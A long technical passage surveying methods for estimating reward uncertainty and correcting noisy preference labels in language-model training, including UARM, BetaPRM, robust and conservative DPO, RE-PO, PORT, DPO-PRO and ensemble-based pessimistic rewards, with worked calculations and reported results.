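Opinions about an output may be skewed, which a normal distribution can't represent because it is symmetric. Pan and colleagues predict several quantiles of the reward distribution instead of assuming its shape. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM), needs a numerical score for each output, so they use the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer, the overall scores in UltraFeedback and the severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

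Minimizing the pinball loss gives the quantiles. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 for a prediction one point too low and 0.1 for a prediction one point too high, so the average loss is smallest at the value with 90% of scores below it. Other quantiles work the same way with different penalties.

UARM then builds an interval in five steps. Suppose the model predicts quantiles at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and for one output these are 1, 4, 5, 7 and 12.

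1. The middle quantile, 5, becomes the reward.
2. Neighboring quantiles mark off four blocks, 1–4, 4–5, 5–7 and 7–12. Each should contain the true score with a probability of 25%.
3. For each m from one to four, UARM finds the shortest run of m neighboring blocks. The shortest single block is 4–5, the shortest run of two is 4–7, the shortest run of three is 1–7, and all four span 1–12.
4. On a calibration set that the model didn't train on, UARM records how many blocks it takes to reach each output's actual score. If the actual score here is 6, the answer is two, because 4–5 misses it and 4–7 includes it.
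5. It sorts these counts and picks the one at position (1 − α)(1 + size of the calibration set), rounded up, where α is the share of misses the developer accepts. This count, m̂, fixes the number of blocks in every later interval.

With 99 calibration outputs and α = 0.1, the position is 90. Suppose 40 outputs need one block, 35 need two, 17 need three and 7 need four. The 90th count is three, so m̂ = 3. Three blocks should contain 75% of the scores, but here they contain 92 of 99. The predicted quantiles were therefore too far apart, and the calibration corrects for this.

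The output above gets the interval 1–7, which is six points wide. Another output with quantiles 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 7 has the same reward of 5, but its three shortest blocks span only 4–5.5. UARM treats the reward with the wider interval as less reliable.

This kind of calibration is called conformal prediction, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the quantiles being accurate. If the new output comes from the same source as the 99 calibration outputs, its count is equally likely to take any position among the 100. It therefore falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time, and when it does, its interval contains the actual score.

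That 90% is an average over outputs. Intervals could reach it by always containing the score for the easiest 80% of outputs and containing it only half the time for the other 20%. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage also approaches 90% for nearly every individual output as the calibration set grows, if the learned quantiles converge to the true ones and each output's score distribution has a single peak. Convergence is least plausible for unusual outputs, where reliable intervals matter most.

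### How well UARM picks out good predictions

Pan and colleagues compared how well UARM and other estimators each predict scores when their estimated uncertainty is low. They ranked the test outputs by each method's uncertainty estimates and computed R² on the less uncertain half. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. For the baseline without uncertainty estimates, they used random halves.

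| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best baseline | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, but its lead over the best baseline was small on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The gap between the stronger methods and the familiar ones, dropout and ensembles, was larger.

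R² is an awkward measure for this comparison because each method selects its own half of the test set, and a half whose true scores vary widely gives a higher R² for the same error. On UltraFeedback, the ensemble had a lower squared error than a baseline called MCNF (0.473 against 0.503) but also a much lower R² (0.632 against 0.769), because the outputs it selected had more similar true scores. The methods also differ in their predictions, not just their rankings, so a high R² isn't necessarily due to the uncertainty estimate.

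The test also uses a fixed set of outputs that no policy has been trained to exploit. Pan and colleagues leave broader evaluation of policy training to future work. Their results support using UARM to decide which scores in an existing dataset to believe, but are weaker evidence of its value during training.

### BetaPRM and the reliability of a reasoning step

For math problems, a developer can check a reward against outcomes instead of opinions. A process reward model scores each step of a solution by estimating the probability q that the step will lead to a correct final answer. To get training labels, developers commonly stop after a step, have a language model finish the solution N times, and count the K attempts that reach the correct answer. They then usually train the reward model to predict K/N, which is a noisy estimate of q. If q is 0.5 and N is 16, K/N has a standard deviation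 of 0.125.

In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a model called BetaPRM on the counts themselves. For each step, it predicts a distribution over q from the Beta family, a flexible set of distributions on values between 0 and 1. One output gives the mean μ, which serves as the reward. Another gives the concentration κ, which measures how tightly the distribution clusters around μ. The distribution's standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

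Combining this distribution with the chance involved in N attempts gives the Beta-Binomial distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible count. With α = μκ, β = (1 − μ)κ and B the Beta function,

P(K) = (N choose K) · B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β)

Training raises the probability of the observed count. Suppose μ is 0.75 and N is 16:

| Observed successes | Probability at κ = 4 | Probability at κ = 40 |
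|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.4% | 19% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.04% |

A confident prediction gets about twice the probability of a less confident one when it is right, and about a fortieth when it is badly wrong. High concentration therefore helps only where the model's predictions are usually accurate.

Because N is known, the formula already accounts for the luck in 16 attempts, and κ only has to describe the remaining uncertainty about q. A reward model trained on single votes cannot separate the two in this way. But κ reflects only how well the model predicts success. An attempt that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still counts as a success, so a step that often leads to such attempts can get a high reward with high confidence.

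Li and colleagues add a penalty proportional to |μ − K/N| · κ, which lowers the concentration κ when the prediction μ differs from the observed rate K/N. They block the penalty's effect on μ so that it doesn't pull the reward toward this noisy rate. In their test with one base model, removing the penalty cut average accuracy from 36.65% to 35.63%.

In that test, a reward model picked one of 16 candidate solutions to each visual math problem. An ordinary process reward model chose the solution with the highest average step reward. BetaPRM also subtracted a penalty for each solution's share of high-uncertainty steps. Averaged over four benchmarks, BetaPRM chose a correct answer 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points more often, depending on the base model. Its step rewards were about as good at finding wrong steps as the ordinary model's, so the improvement probably doesn't come from better rewards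 alone.

Li and colleagues also used the uncertainty to decide when to stop generating candidates. They compared BetaPRM with an ordinary model that used √(μ(1 − μ)) as its uncertainty. This substitute is calculated from the reward μ alone, so it adds no information, and it is highest when the reward is near 0.5. On one benchmark, MathVision, BetaPRM reached 25.99% with 965,000 tokens, while the ordinary model reached 22.37% with 1,225,000. The two setups used different reward models, so the gap doesn't show how much κ itself helped. These experiments cover only answer selection at test time, not policy training.

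### Calibration under a changing policy

UARM's coverage guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that a new output must be like another random draw from the same pool as the calibration set. Policy training violates this requirement because every update changes the distribution of outputs and favors those that the reward model scores too highly.

Suppose all outputs are equally good, but the reward model overrates 5% of them by half a point, enough to put their true rewards outside their intervals. Under the reference policy, the intervals contain the true reward 95% of the time. As calculated earlier, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 makes each overrated output 148 times as likely relative to the others. Overrated outputs then make up 89% of what it produces, so the intervals contain the true reward only 11% of the time, even though the reward model and its intervals haven't changed.

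Intervals can still widen on unfamiliar outputs, but the theorem doesn't ensure that they widen enough. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during policy training may make UARM less reliable, and they propose recalibrating during training as future work. Recalibrating would require new scores for the current policy's outputs, and the guarantee would weaken again as soon as the policy changed.

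An ensemble offers no guarantee to begin with, but its disagreement can also stop being informative. Zhai and colleagues tracked this disagreement while training a policy to write summaries. With the ordinary LoRA ensemble, average disagreement rose steeply as the KL divergence from the starting policy went from 0 to 50. At divergences of roughly 50 to 100, it did little to distinguish good summaries from those of an overoptimized policy. With the diversified ensemble, average disagreement kept rising gradually. This is encouraging, but it shows only that disagreement increases as the policy drifts, not that the summaries with the most disagreement have the most inflated scores.

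Reward models that look equally good on a fixed policy can also behave differently once training starts. Fang and colleagues compared three models trained without anchors: a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares, one trained on majority labels, and a mean-and-variance model. They found that all three did about equally well at choosing among an untrained policy's outputs, but when they trained the policy with PPO, the gold reward soon declined under the majority-label and mean-and-variance models. A developer therefore needs to check an estimator on outputs from several stages of training, with fresh judgments at each stage.

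### The policy's own confidence

Some training methods instead reward the policy for being confident in its own answers. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework with several of these methods for problems that have no reference answer. One rewards low entropy, meaning that the policy concentrates its probability on a few options. Another samples several answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one.

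Unlike the estimators above, which measure how far a reward model's score may be from the truth, self-confidence only measures how concentrated the policy's own distribution is. Suppose the policy gives ten answers to a math problem, of which seven make the same mistake and three are right. A majority reward gives each wrong answer 1 and each right answer 0. Under GRPO, the wrong answers get an advantage of +0.65 and the right ones −1.53, the opposite signs from those a correct checker would give, so training makes the mistake more common.

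A reliability weight can't cause this reversal by itself, because it shrinks an advantage without changing its sign, whereas confidence used as the reward determines the sign. The policy can also increase a confidence reward by becoming more certain, even if its answers don't improve.

If seven of the ten answers had been right, the majority reward would have matched the correct checker exactly. Self-confidence rewards can therefore help on problems the policy already tends to solve. Yang and colleagues warn that an overconfident policy may reinforce its own errors and that answers sampled from one policy may share a mistake. Their framework includes checks against this. One method, TraPO, tracks how often the policy gives the majority answer during training and keeps an unlabeled question only if the pattern resembles that of questions with verified answers. With 10% of the labels, some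 configurations of the framework beat fully supervised training on standard reasoning benchmarks, so a small amount of outside evidence may be enough to make self-generated rewards useful.

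## Weighting and correcting preference labels

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on labeled pairs, so it shows most plainly what a wrong label does. If u is the implicit reward, β log(π / π₀), of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ(u)

This is the usual reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of a learned score. Each pair's gradient is therefore again scaled by 1 − σ(u), where σ(u) is the probability the policy assigns to the recorded preference label.

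At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so u is zero and every pair pulls with a strength of 0.5, whether its label is right or wrong. As the policy learns the common pattern, correctly labeled pairs pull less and mislabeled pairs pull more. If 20% of the labels are wrong, and the policy gives correct labels a probability of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, the wrong labels supply 69% of the total pull. Most datasets contain only one label per pair, and the loss on a single label keeps falling as u grows, so a policy that trains for long enough can memorize the wrong labels.

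A developer can handle unreliable preference labels by smoothing them all, correcting the loss for a known flip rate, or giving each label its own weight.

### Smoothing and correcting the loss

Label smoothing replaces a certain verdict with a probability. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, uses

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u)

where ε is the assumed flip rate. The pull is now 1 − ε − σ(u), which reaches zero at σ(u) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, the policy stops at a gap of 1.39 instead of widening it forever.

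Smoothing limits memorization, but it doesn't correct for flipped labels. In the earlier example, flipping 20% of the labels lowers a true preference of 0.90 to a recorded 0.74 and shrinks the learned gap from 2.20 to 1.05. Smoothing by 20% lowers the preference further, to 0.64, and the gap to 0.59.

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan published in 2024, reverses the shrinkage instead. With ℓ(u) = −log σ(u), its loss is

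[(1 − ε) ℓ(u) − ε ℓ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose u is the gap in favor of the true winner. A correct label, which has probability 1 − ε, gives the loss above. A flipped label, which has probability ε, gives the same expression with the sign of u reversed. The average of the numerator is

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε) ℓ(u) − ε ℓ(−u)] + ε[(1 − ε) ℓ(−u) − ε ℓ(u)] = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(u)

The ℓ(−u) terms cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ(u), the loss on clean labels. The correction is therefore unbiased.

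The correction also makes each label's influence more variable. Since ℓ(−u) = ℓ(u) + u, the corrected loss equals ℓ(u) − εu / (1 − 2ε), which adds a constant pull of ε / (1 − 2ε) toward the recorded preference. Under plain DPO, the pulls from a correct label and a flipped label on the same pair differ by 1. Under robust DPO they differ by 1 / (1 − 2ε), so the variance of the pull due to label flips is ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)².

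| Flip rate | Variance, plain DPO | Variance, robust DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 1.31 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 6.00 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.25 | 24.8 | 100 |

At a 40% flip rate, the corrected pull needs 25 times as many pairs as the plain one for the same precision. Plain training also needs far more data at high flip rates, because noisy labels contain less information and no correction can restore it. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) finds that when preferred and rejected responses are hard to tell apart, the number of pairs that ordinary preference training needs grows with the flip rate ε at least as fast as 1 / (1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors.

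The developer also has to know ε, and guessing too low is safer than guessing too high. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, the recorded 0.74 becomes 0.80, which is too low but harmless. If the developer assumes 30%, it becomes 0.5 + 0.24 / 0.4 = 1.10. A probability can't exceed 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens without limit.

In tests with added flips, robust DPO's correction has done better than smoothing. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset, and trained LLaMA2-7B on them. Plain DPO reached a win rate of 56.8%, smoothing 60.5% and robust DPO 62.1%. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) compared each method's summaries directly with plain DPO's, also at 30% flips. Robust DPO won 54% of the comparisons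 and lost 12%, but smoothing won only 11% and lost 36%. The two papers therefore disagree about whether smoothing improves on plain DPO. They used different data and settings, and the results don't show which difference explains the disagreement.

### RE-PO: inferring which labels are wrong

Smoothing and correction treat every label alike. A weight for each label can do more, but only if it depends on the verdict. Suppose q is the recorded share of votes for the first output, and a developer multiplies the loss by g₁ on votes for the first output and by g₂ on votes for the second. Qu and colleagues show that the best gap is then

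log(q / (1 − q)) + log(g₁ / g₂)

Weighting votes for both outputs equally leaves the gap unchanged and only alters the pair's influence relative to other pairs. To restore a gap of 2.20 from a recorded 0.74, a developer must give votes for the first output 3.2 times the weight of votes for the second. The developer therefore needs some evidence about which verdict is right before choosing the weights.

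Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine the policy's current verdict with the annotator's record. Their method uses expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating hidden facts and refitting a model to those estimates. The hidden fact here is whether each label is correct. Each annotator has a reliability η, the probability that one of their labels is correct, and training repeats four steps:

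1. Compute p = σ(u), the probability that the policy gives to the recorded verdict.
2. Compute the probability that the label is correct, w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
3. Update the policy with the loss −w log σ(u) − (1 − w) log σ(−u).
4. Move each annotator's η toward the average w of their labels.

Suppose the policy gives a label a probability of 0.2. If the annotator is 90% reliable, w = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69. If the annotator is 60% reliable, w = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32) = 0.27.

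The loss in step 3 is label smoothing with a separate smoothing rate, 1 − w, for each label. Its pull toward the recorded verdict is w − p:

| Policy's probability for the label | Plain DPO | RE-PO, 90% reliable | RE-PO, 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

Plain DPO makes its largest updates on the labels that the policy considers least plausible, while RE-PO barely updates on them. Cao and colleagues say that a weight near zero reverses the direction of training, toward the true preference. The formula doesn't support this for an annotator with η above one half, because w is then always larger than p, so training still moves the policy weakly toward the given label. If the policy ends up with the right preference on a mislabeled pair, it must have learned it from other pairs.

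Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a policy's answers with reference answers. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with DPO and three related losses. RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate in all eight combinations, by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points. With DPO, the win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama. Label smoothing raised the win rate in four of the eight combinations and beat RE-PO in two. Robust DPO matched plain DPO on Mistral but reached only 37.3% on Llama. These datasets had no added flips, so the true flip rate ε was unknown, which may be why Robust DPO did worse here.

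The 7-point gain depends on the settings. RE-PO started every η at 0.9 and moved it 10% of the way toward each batch's average. When Cao and colleagues changed either number, Mistral's score fell to between 30.1% and 33.4%. Those scores are still above plain DPO's, but they compared settings on the same benchmark they used to measure the gain, so part of the gain may come from picking the best setting.

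The UltraFeedback data in these runs didn't identify the annotators, so RE-PO treated all the labels as one person's. On MultiPref, which identifies 227 annotators, it estimated each annotator's reliability. The length-controlled win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral.

### Learning the weights

RE-PO's formula assumes that an annotator is equally reliable on every pair. Qu and colleagues instead train a small network to set the weights. For each pair, it takes the difference and the sum of the two implicit rewards and outputs a weight between 0 and 1.

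Clean labels are expensive, so Qu and colleagues train the network using consistency as the signal. They translate a prompt into Chinese and back, which changes the wording but should leave the better response the same. If the policy gives one response at least a 60% chance of being better under the original prompt, that preference becomes the target for the reworded prompt. The method raises the weight of a training pair if learning from it would also make the policy more consistent. To check this with little compute, it shifts the policy's parameters slightly in both directions along the gradient of the consistency loss and measures how the pair's loss changes.

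In experiments with Llama-2-7B, Qu and colleagues flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in TL;DR, a summarization dataset, and in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). The last column below is calculated from their average weights.

| Dataset and added flips | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped | Flipped pairs' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
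| TL;DR, 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
| TL;DR, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| HH, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| HH, 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| HH, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

The weights halve the flipped pairs' influence on TL;DR with 20% flips, but have almost no effect on HH with 40% flips. Im and Li cite an estimate that 25% to 30% of the HH labels were wrong before any were flipped. If a quarter were wrong, adding 40% flips would bring the total to 45%, close to the 50% at which labels contain no information.

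The policies show a similar pattern. With 20% of labels flipped on TL;DR, the learned weights beat plain DPO in 62% of comparisons, while robust DPO beat it in 45%. With 40% flipped on HH, both methods beat plain DPO in about 41% of comparisons. A much simpler weight, σ(u), which increases as the policy agrees more strongly with the label, did as well as the learned weights in two of the six settings but clearly worse in others.

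DORM, a method for training reward models, also learns weights for preference pairs, but it adjusts them to improve the reward model's performance on a validation set. This adds evidence from outside the noisy training labels, provided that the validation labels are better. Qu and colleagues tried something similar in DPO by replacing their consistency signal with clean preference labels. The clean labels did slightly better than the consistency signal on TL;DR with 40% of labels flipped, and no better elsewhere. With 800 prompts per comparison, most of the differences could be due to chance. Qu and colleagues suggest that a small clean set may not represent the full range of preferences. The similar results are still surprising, and it would be risky to conclude from one base model that clean labels add nothing.

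All these weights apply to a whole pair, although a bad response can contain good sentences. PORT gives each token position its own weight, which falls when the rejected response's token ranks higher in probability within the batch than the chosen response's token. With 40% of labels flipped on HH, Zhu and colleagues report a win rate of 65.9% for PORT and 53.4% for plain DPO. But their formula, 1.5 · exp(−0.3 · difference in rank), only produces weights between 1.1 and 2.0, so every token counts for more than in plain DPO, much as if β were larger. Without a comparison against DPO at a larger β, it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from distinguishing good tokens from bad ones.

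### How much damage label noise does

Label noise often seems mild when measured by accuracy on held-out pairs. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, whose annotators rate each comparison on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their model learns thresholds that divide the reward gap between two responses into seven ranges, one for each level. When they replaced 25% of the labels with random levels, accuracy on RewardBench matched the 84% reached with clean labels. The model still learned something useful when they replaced 50%.

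However, a random replacement label reverses the original verdict at only three of the seven levels, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of them, and replacing 50% reverses about 21%.

Im and Li find that accuracy withstands more flipped labels when the model's embeddings of the two classes are far apart, because many similar examples then point in the same direction and random flips cancel out. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to tell statements that express a given attitude from statements that don't, and flipped up to half of the labels. For "willingness to make acausal trades", the embeddings of the two kinds of statement were far apart, and accuracy stayed high until a large share of the labels were flipped. For "desire to remove safety precautions", they were much closer together, and accuracy soon began to fall in a nearly straight line toward 50%.

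Win rates can fall much faster. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yang Gao, Dana Alon and Donald Metzler in which ten more percentage points of label noise could lower the win rate by tens of points. Direct measurements in *PORT* show a smaller drop. As the share of flipped labels on HH rose from 20% to 40%, plain DPO's win rate fell from 59.3% to 53.4%, or about three points for every ten points of noise.

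Random flips can lower win rates while accuracy stays stable because they shrink the reward gap without reversing it. Accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, while the policy also depends on the size of the gap. For the earlier pair with a true preference of 0.90, accuracy stays at 100% at any flip rate below one half. But with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy produces the better output 90% of the time with clean labels, 74% with 20% flips and 58% with 40% flips. A smaller β would raise these shares but also amplify other reward errors.

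This example loses about eight points for every ten points of noise. Memorized mistakes could make the fall steeper. Using win rate as the measure could also make it steeper, because when two policies' outputs are close in quality, a small decline can turn many narrow wins into losses.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of a model's errors. On RewardBench, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model made 433 errors, with an average gap of 3.83 points in favor of the wrong response. The seven-level model made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues see this as a large advantage for policy training. Part of the difference in gaps may only reflect a smaller reward scale, because the units of a reward are arbitrary and their method penalizes large thresholds. Dividing the size of each model's errors by its typical gap would make the comparison fairer.

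### DPO-PRO and the price of caution

When most labels are right, protection against wrong ones can cost more than it saves. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed a method called DPO-PRO that starts from a soft label q, the estimated probability that the first output is better. This can be a share of annotators' votes or the average of several verdicts from an AI judge. For each pair, the method trains on the least favorable preference close to q:

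- q − √(ρq(1 − q)) if the policy currently favors the first output
- q + √(ρq(1 − q)) if it favors the second

The constant ρ sets the amount of caution. With ρ = 0.1 and q = 0.70, a policy that favors the first output trains toward 0.56. With q = 0.60, the target falls to 0.45, so a policy that favors either output is pushed back toward the other, and the best gap is zero. The same happens for every q between 0.35 and 0.65, so DPO-PRO learns no preference from these pairs, even if q accurately measures what people want. If q is exactly 0 or 1, the adjustment is zero and DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO, so it has no effect on ordinary data with a single verdict per pair.

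Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on a maternal health program in which workers can phone only some of the enrolled women each week. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters turned instructions such as "prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries" into formulas for choosing whom to call. An AI judge compared each pair of formulas ten times to produce q. On clean data, plain DPO had a win rate of 55.0% and DPO-PRO had 35.3%. When 30% of the preference labels were flipped, plain DPO's win rate fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO's rose to 63.9%.

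The result on clean data fits how DPO-PRO works, because many of these comparisons are ambiguous and DPO-PRO ignores the closest ones. The result on noisy data is harder to believe, because DPO-PRO's win rate rose by almost 29 points when the researchers corrupted its training data. Noise shouldn't make a method better, so chance or some peculiarity of the evaluation probably contributed.

The differences were smaller on UltraFeedback. With an AI judge, plain DPO scored slightly higher than the best version of DPO-PRO on clean labels (43.8% against 43.2%) and with 30% of labels flipped (36.2% against 35.2%). DPO-PRO scored higher with 60% flipped (29.0% against 27.0%), but most labels are then wrong, so a method can score higher by learning less from them. With a reward model as the judge, DPO-PRO scored higher than DPO on clean labels but lower with 30% flipped, although Kim and colleagues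 describe it as ahead at every noise level.

### When the policy grades its own labels

RE-PO and the learned weights both discount a label when the policy gives it a low probability. The probability may be low because the label is wrong, or because the policy hasn't yet learned to prefer the correct response. In the second case, discounting slows learning most where the policy is most wrong. For example, if the policy gives a correct label a probability of 0.05 and the annotator is 90% reliable, RE-PO sets w to 0.32, and the label's pull drops from 0.95 to 0.27.

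Cao and colleagues reply that they start from strong instruction-tuned models, which already rank most pairs sensibly. They concede that with a badly misaligned model, RE-PO might give high weight to the wrong labels. With DPO, however, a good starting model protects against this less than their reply suggests. The implicit reward gap is zero at the start for any model, so RE-PO first gives every label from an annotator the same weight. The gap later reflects the most common patterns in the training labels and whatever the model generalizes from them, so labels that depart from those patterns are the most likely to lose weight. For example, if longer answers win in most pairs, a correct label that favors a short answer can look like a mistake.

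In an experiment in *PORT*, Zhu and colleagues split 128 pairs into two halves by how clearly the untrained policy separated the better response from the worse one. Both halves trained at about the same speed under plain DPO, but the unclear half lagged well behind under PORT. They present this as protection against noise, since annotators make more mistakes on close calls. But they sorted the pairs by difficulty, not by whether their labels were wrong, so the result equally shows that PORT learns less from hard pairs with correct labels.

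A small model may lose little by skipping pairs it can't learn from. Selective DPO, a 2025 method by Chengqian Gao and colleagues, filters out pairs that are too difficult for the model, whether or not their labels are correct. This reasoning justifies dropping difficult pairs, but not pairs that express easily learned preferences that only some people hold.

Suppose the policy has learned that most people like headings and bullet points, and gives a probability of 0.2 to each label from the annotator who uses a screen reader and always prefers plain text. RE-PO starts with a reliability estimate η of 0.90. If the policy stays fixed and each round sets η to the average weight, the estimate falls to 0.69, then 0.36, then 0.12. Once η drops below one half, w is smaller than p, and RE-PO trains the policy against this person's labels. In practice η moves more slowly, and the annotator's labels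 on other subjects would help keep it higher. But consistency doesn't protect the annotator, because RE-PO treats each disagreement with the policy as further evidence of unreliability.

On MultiPref, Cao and colleagues estimated high reliability for most annotators and low reliability for a smaller group. The smaller group may include careless people, but it may also include people with different tastes, since Zhang and colleagues had attributed most of the disagreement in the same dataset to taste. The higher AlpacaEval 2 scores come from a single AI judge, so they can't show whether responses got worse for a minority of users.

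The best evidence for RE-PO's reliability estimates comes from a controlled test in which Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth and flipped some of them at known rates. The estimated reliability closely followed the true one with both one and two simulated annotators, so the method can measure random carelessness. But because random flips have no pattern, the test doesn't show what happens to labels that are unusual for a good reason.

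Applying the weights only after some training can help. Zhu and colleagues analyze uniform flips and find that weighting helps once the flip rate exceeds the average probability that the policy gives to the wrong verdict. That probability is one half at the start, so early down-weighting removes more correct signal than noise. Down-weighting becomes useful later, when flipped labels dominate the gradient. The delay gives the policy some time to learn rare patterns, but it doesn't help a preference that stays in the minority throughout.

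Evidence that doesn't come from the policy is a better safeguard, such as the annotator's rating of how much better a response is, as in the seven-level labels. A developer can turn these ratings into soft labels, for example 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better", so that someone with a strong minority preference keeps their influence. Choosing the numbers by hand is unreliable. With Llama on HelpSteer2, Afsharrad and colleagues got an average RewardBench accuracy of 72% from such soft labels and 84% from learned thresholds, but the soft labels did better with Zephyr as the base model.

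The lowest-weighted labels are also worth reading. The examples Cao and colleagues publish look like real mistakes, such as a preference for an answer that ignores the prompt, but a few chosen examples can't show how often RE-PO rejects a correct label. To estimate that rate, a developer could have people, including some who share the minority's needs, judge a random sample of the rejected labels.

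## Lowering or reshaping uncertain rewards

Even with better labels, some rewards will be wrong, so a developer may also want to change the rewards themselves. Some methods estimate how uncertain each reward is and lower the uncertain ones. Others limit how much any output can gain from a very high score, which doesn't require an uncertainty estimate.

### Three rules for an ensemble

An ensemble gives each output several scores, which a developer has to combine into one reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

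- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization

Suppose ten reward models score an output, and eight give it 2 while two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the minimum is −2. The variance is 2.56, so the third rule, which subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, gives −0.08 when λ = 0.5.

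The mean offers limited protection, because if one of the ten models overrates an output by ten points, the reward still rises by one point. The minimum exceeds the true reward only if every model overrates the output, but it ignores the other nine scores. The variance rule uses all ten, but the developer has to choose λ, and the right choice depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies the mean by ten and the variance by a hundred.

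### The entropic pessimistic reward

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of an output as uncertain, with a distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score equal probability. An imaginary adversary replaces p with a worse distribution Q, but pays a cost for moving away from p. The adversary minimizes

average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

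The solution uses the same step as the optimal policy did earlier. Let Q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / Z, where Z = E[exp(−r/β)] is an average under p. Taking logarithms and averaging under Q gives

β · KL(Q ‖ Q\*) = β · KL(Q ‖ p) + average of r under Q + β log Z

The adversary's objective therefore equals β · KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β log Z. Only the first term depends on Q, and it is zero when Q = Q\*. The lowest value the adversary can reach is

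pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

In the example with β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of the low score from 20% to 93%, which lowers the average reward to −1.73. Adding the penalty of 1.27 for this change gives a pessimistic reward of −0.46.

When β is very large, any change to p costs too much, and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, change is nearly free. The exponential of the lowest score then dominates the average, and the formula gives the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, then E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−m/β + v/(2β²)), and the formula gives the adjusted reward mentioned earlier, m − v/(2β). This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions the variance rule is only an approximation, and it can be a poor one:

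| β | Mean | Exact pessimistic reward | Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 1.07 | −2 |
| 1 | 1.20 | −0.46 | −0.08 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 1.20 | −1.60 | −3.92 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | −1.84 | −11.60 | −2 |

These figures use the population variance, which divides by ten. Dividing by nine, as Hahami and colleagues do, would change −0.08 to −0.22 and −3.92 to −4.49.

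At β = 1 the variance rule lowers the reward too little, because it doesn't account for the two dissenting scores being far below the rest. Below β = 0.4 it gives a reward under −2, which is lower than any score in the ensemble. The rule can also lower an output's reward when its scores improve. If all ten models give −2, the variance is zero and the reward is −2. If two of those scores rise to 2, the variance rule at β = 1 gives −2.48, while the exact formula gives −1.78.

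Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single very low score when β is small, and a few scores give little information about the finer shape of p. But the variance is also hard to estimate. They calculate that its relative error with five members is about 71%. The exact formula at least stays between the minimum and the mean, and it exceeds the minimum by at most β log K, where K is the number of members. With five members and β = 0.01, that is 0.016 points, so at such a low β a developer could simply use the minimum.

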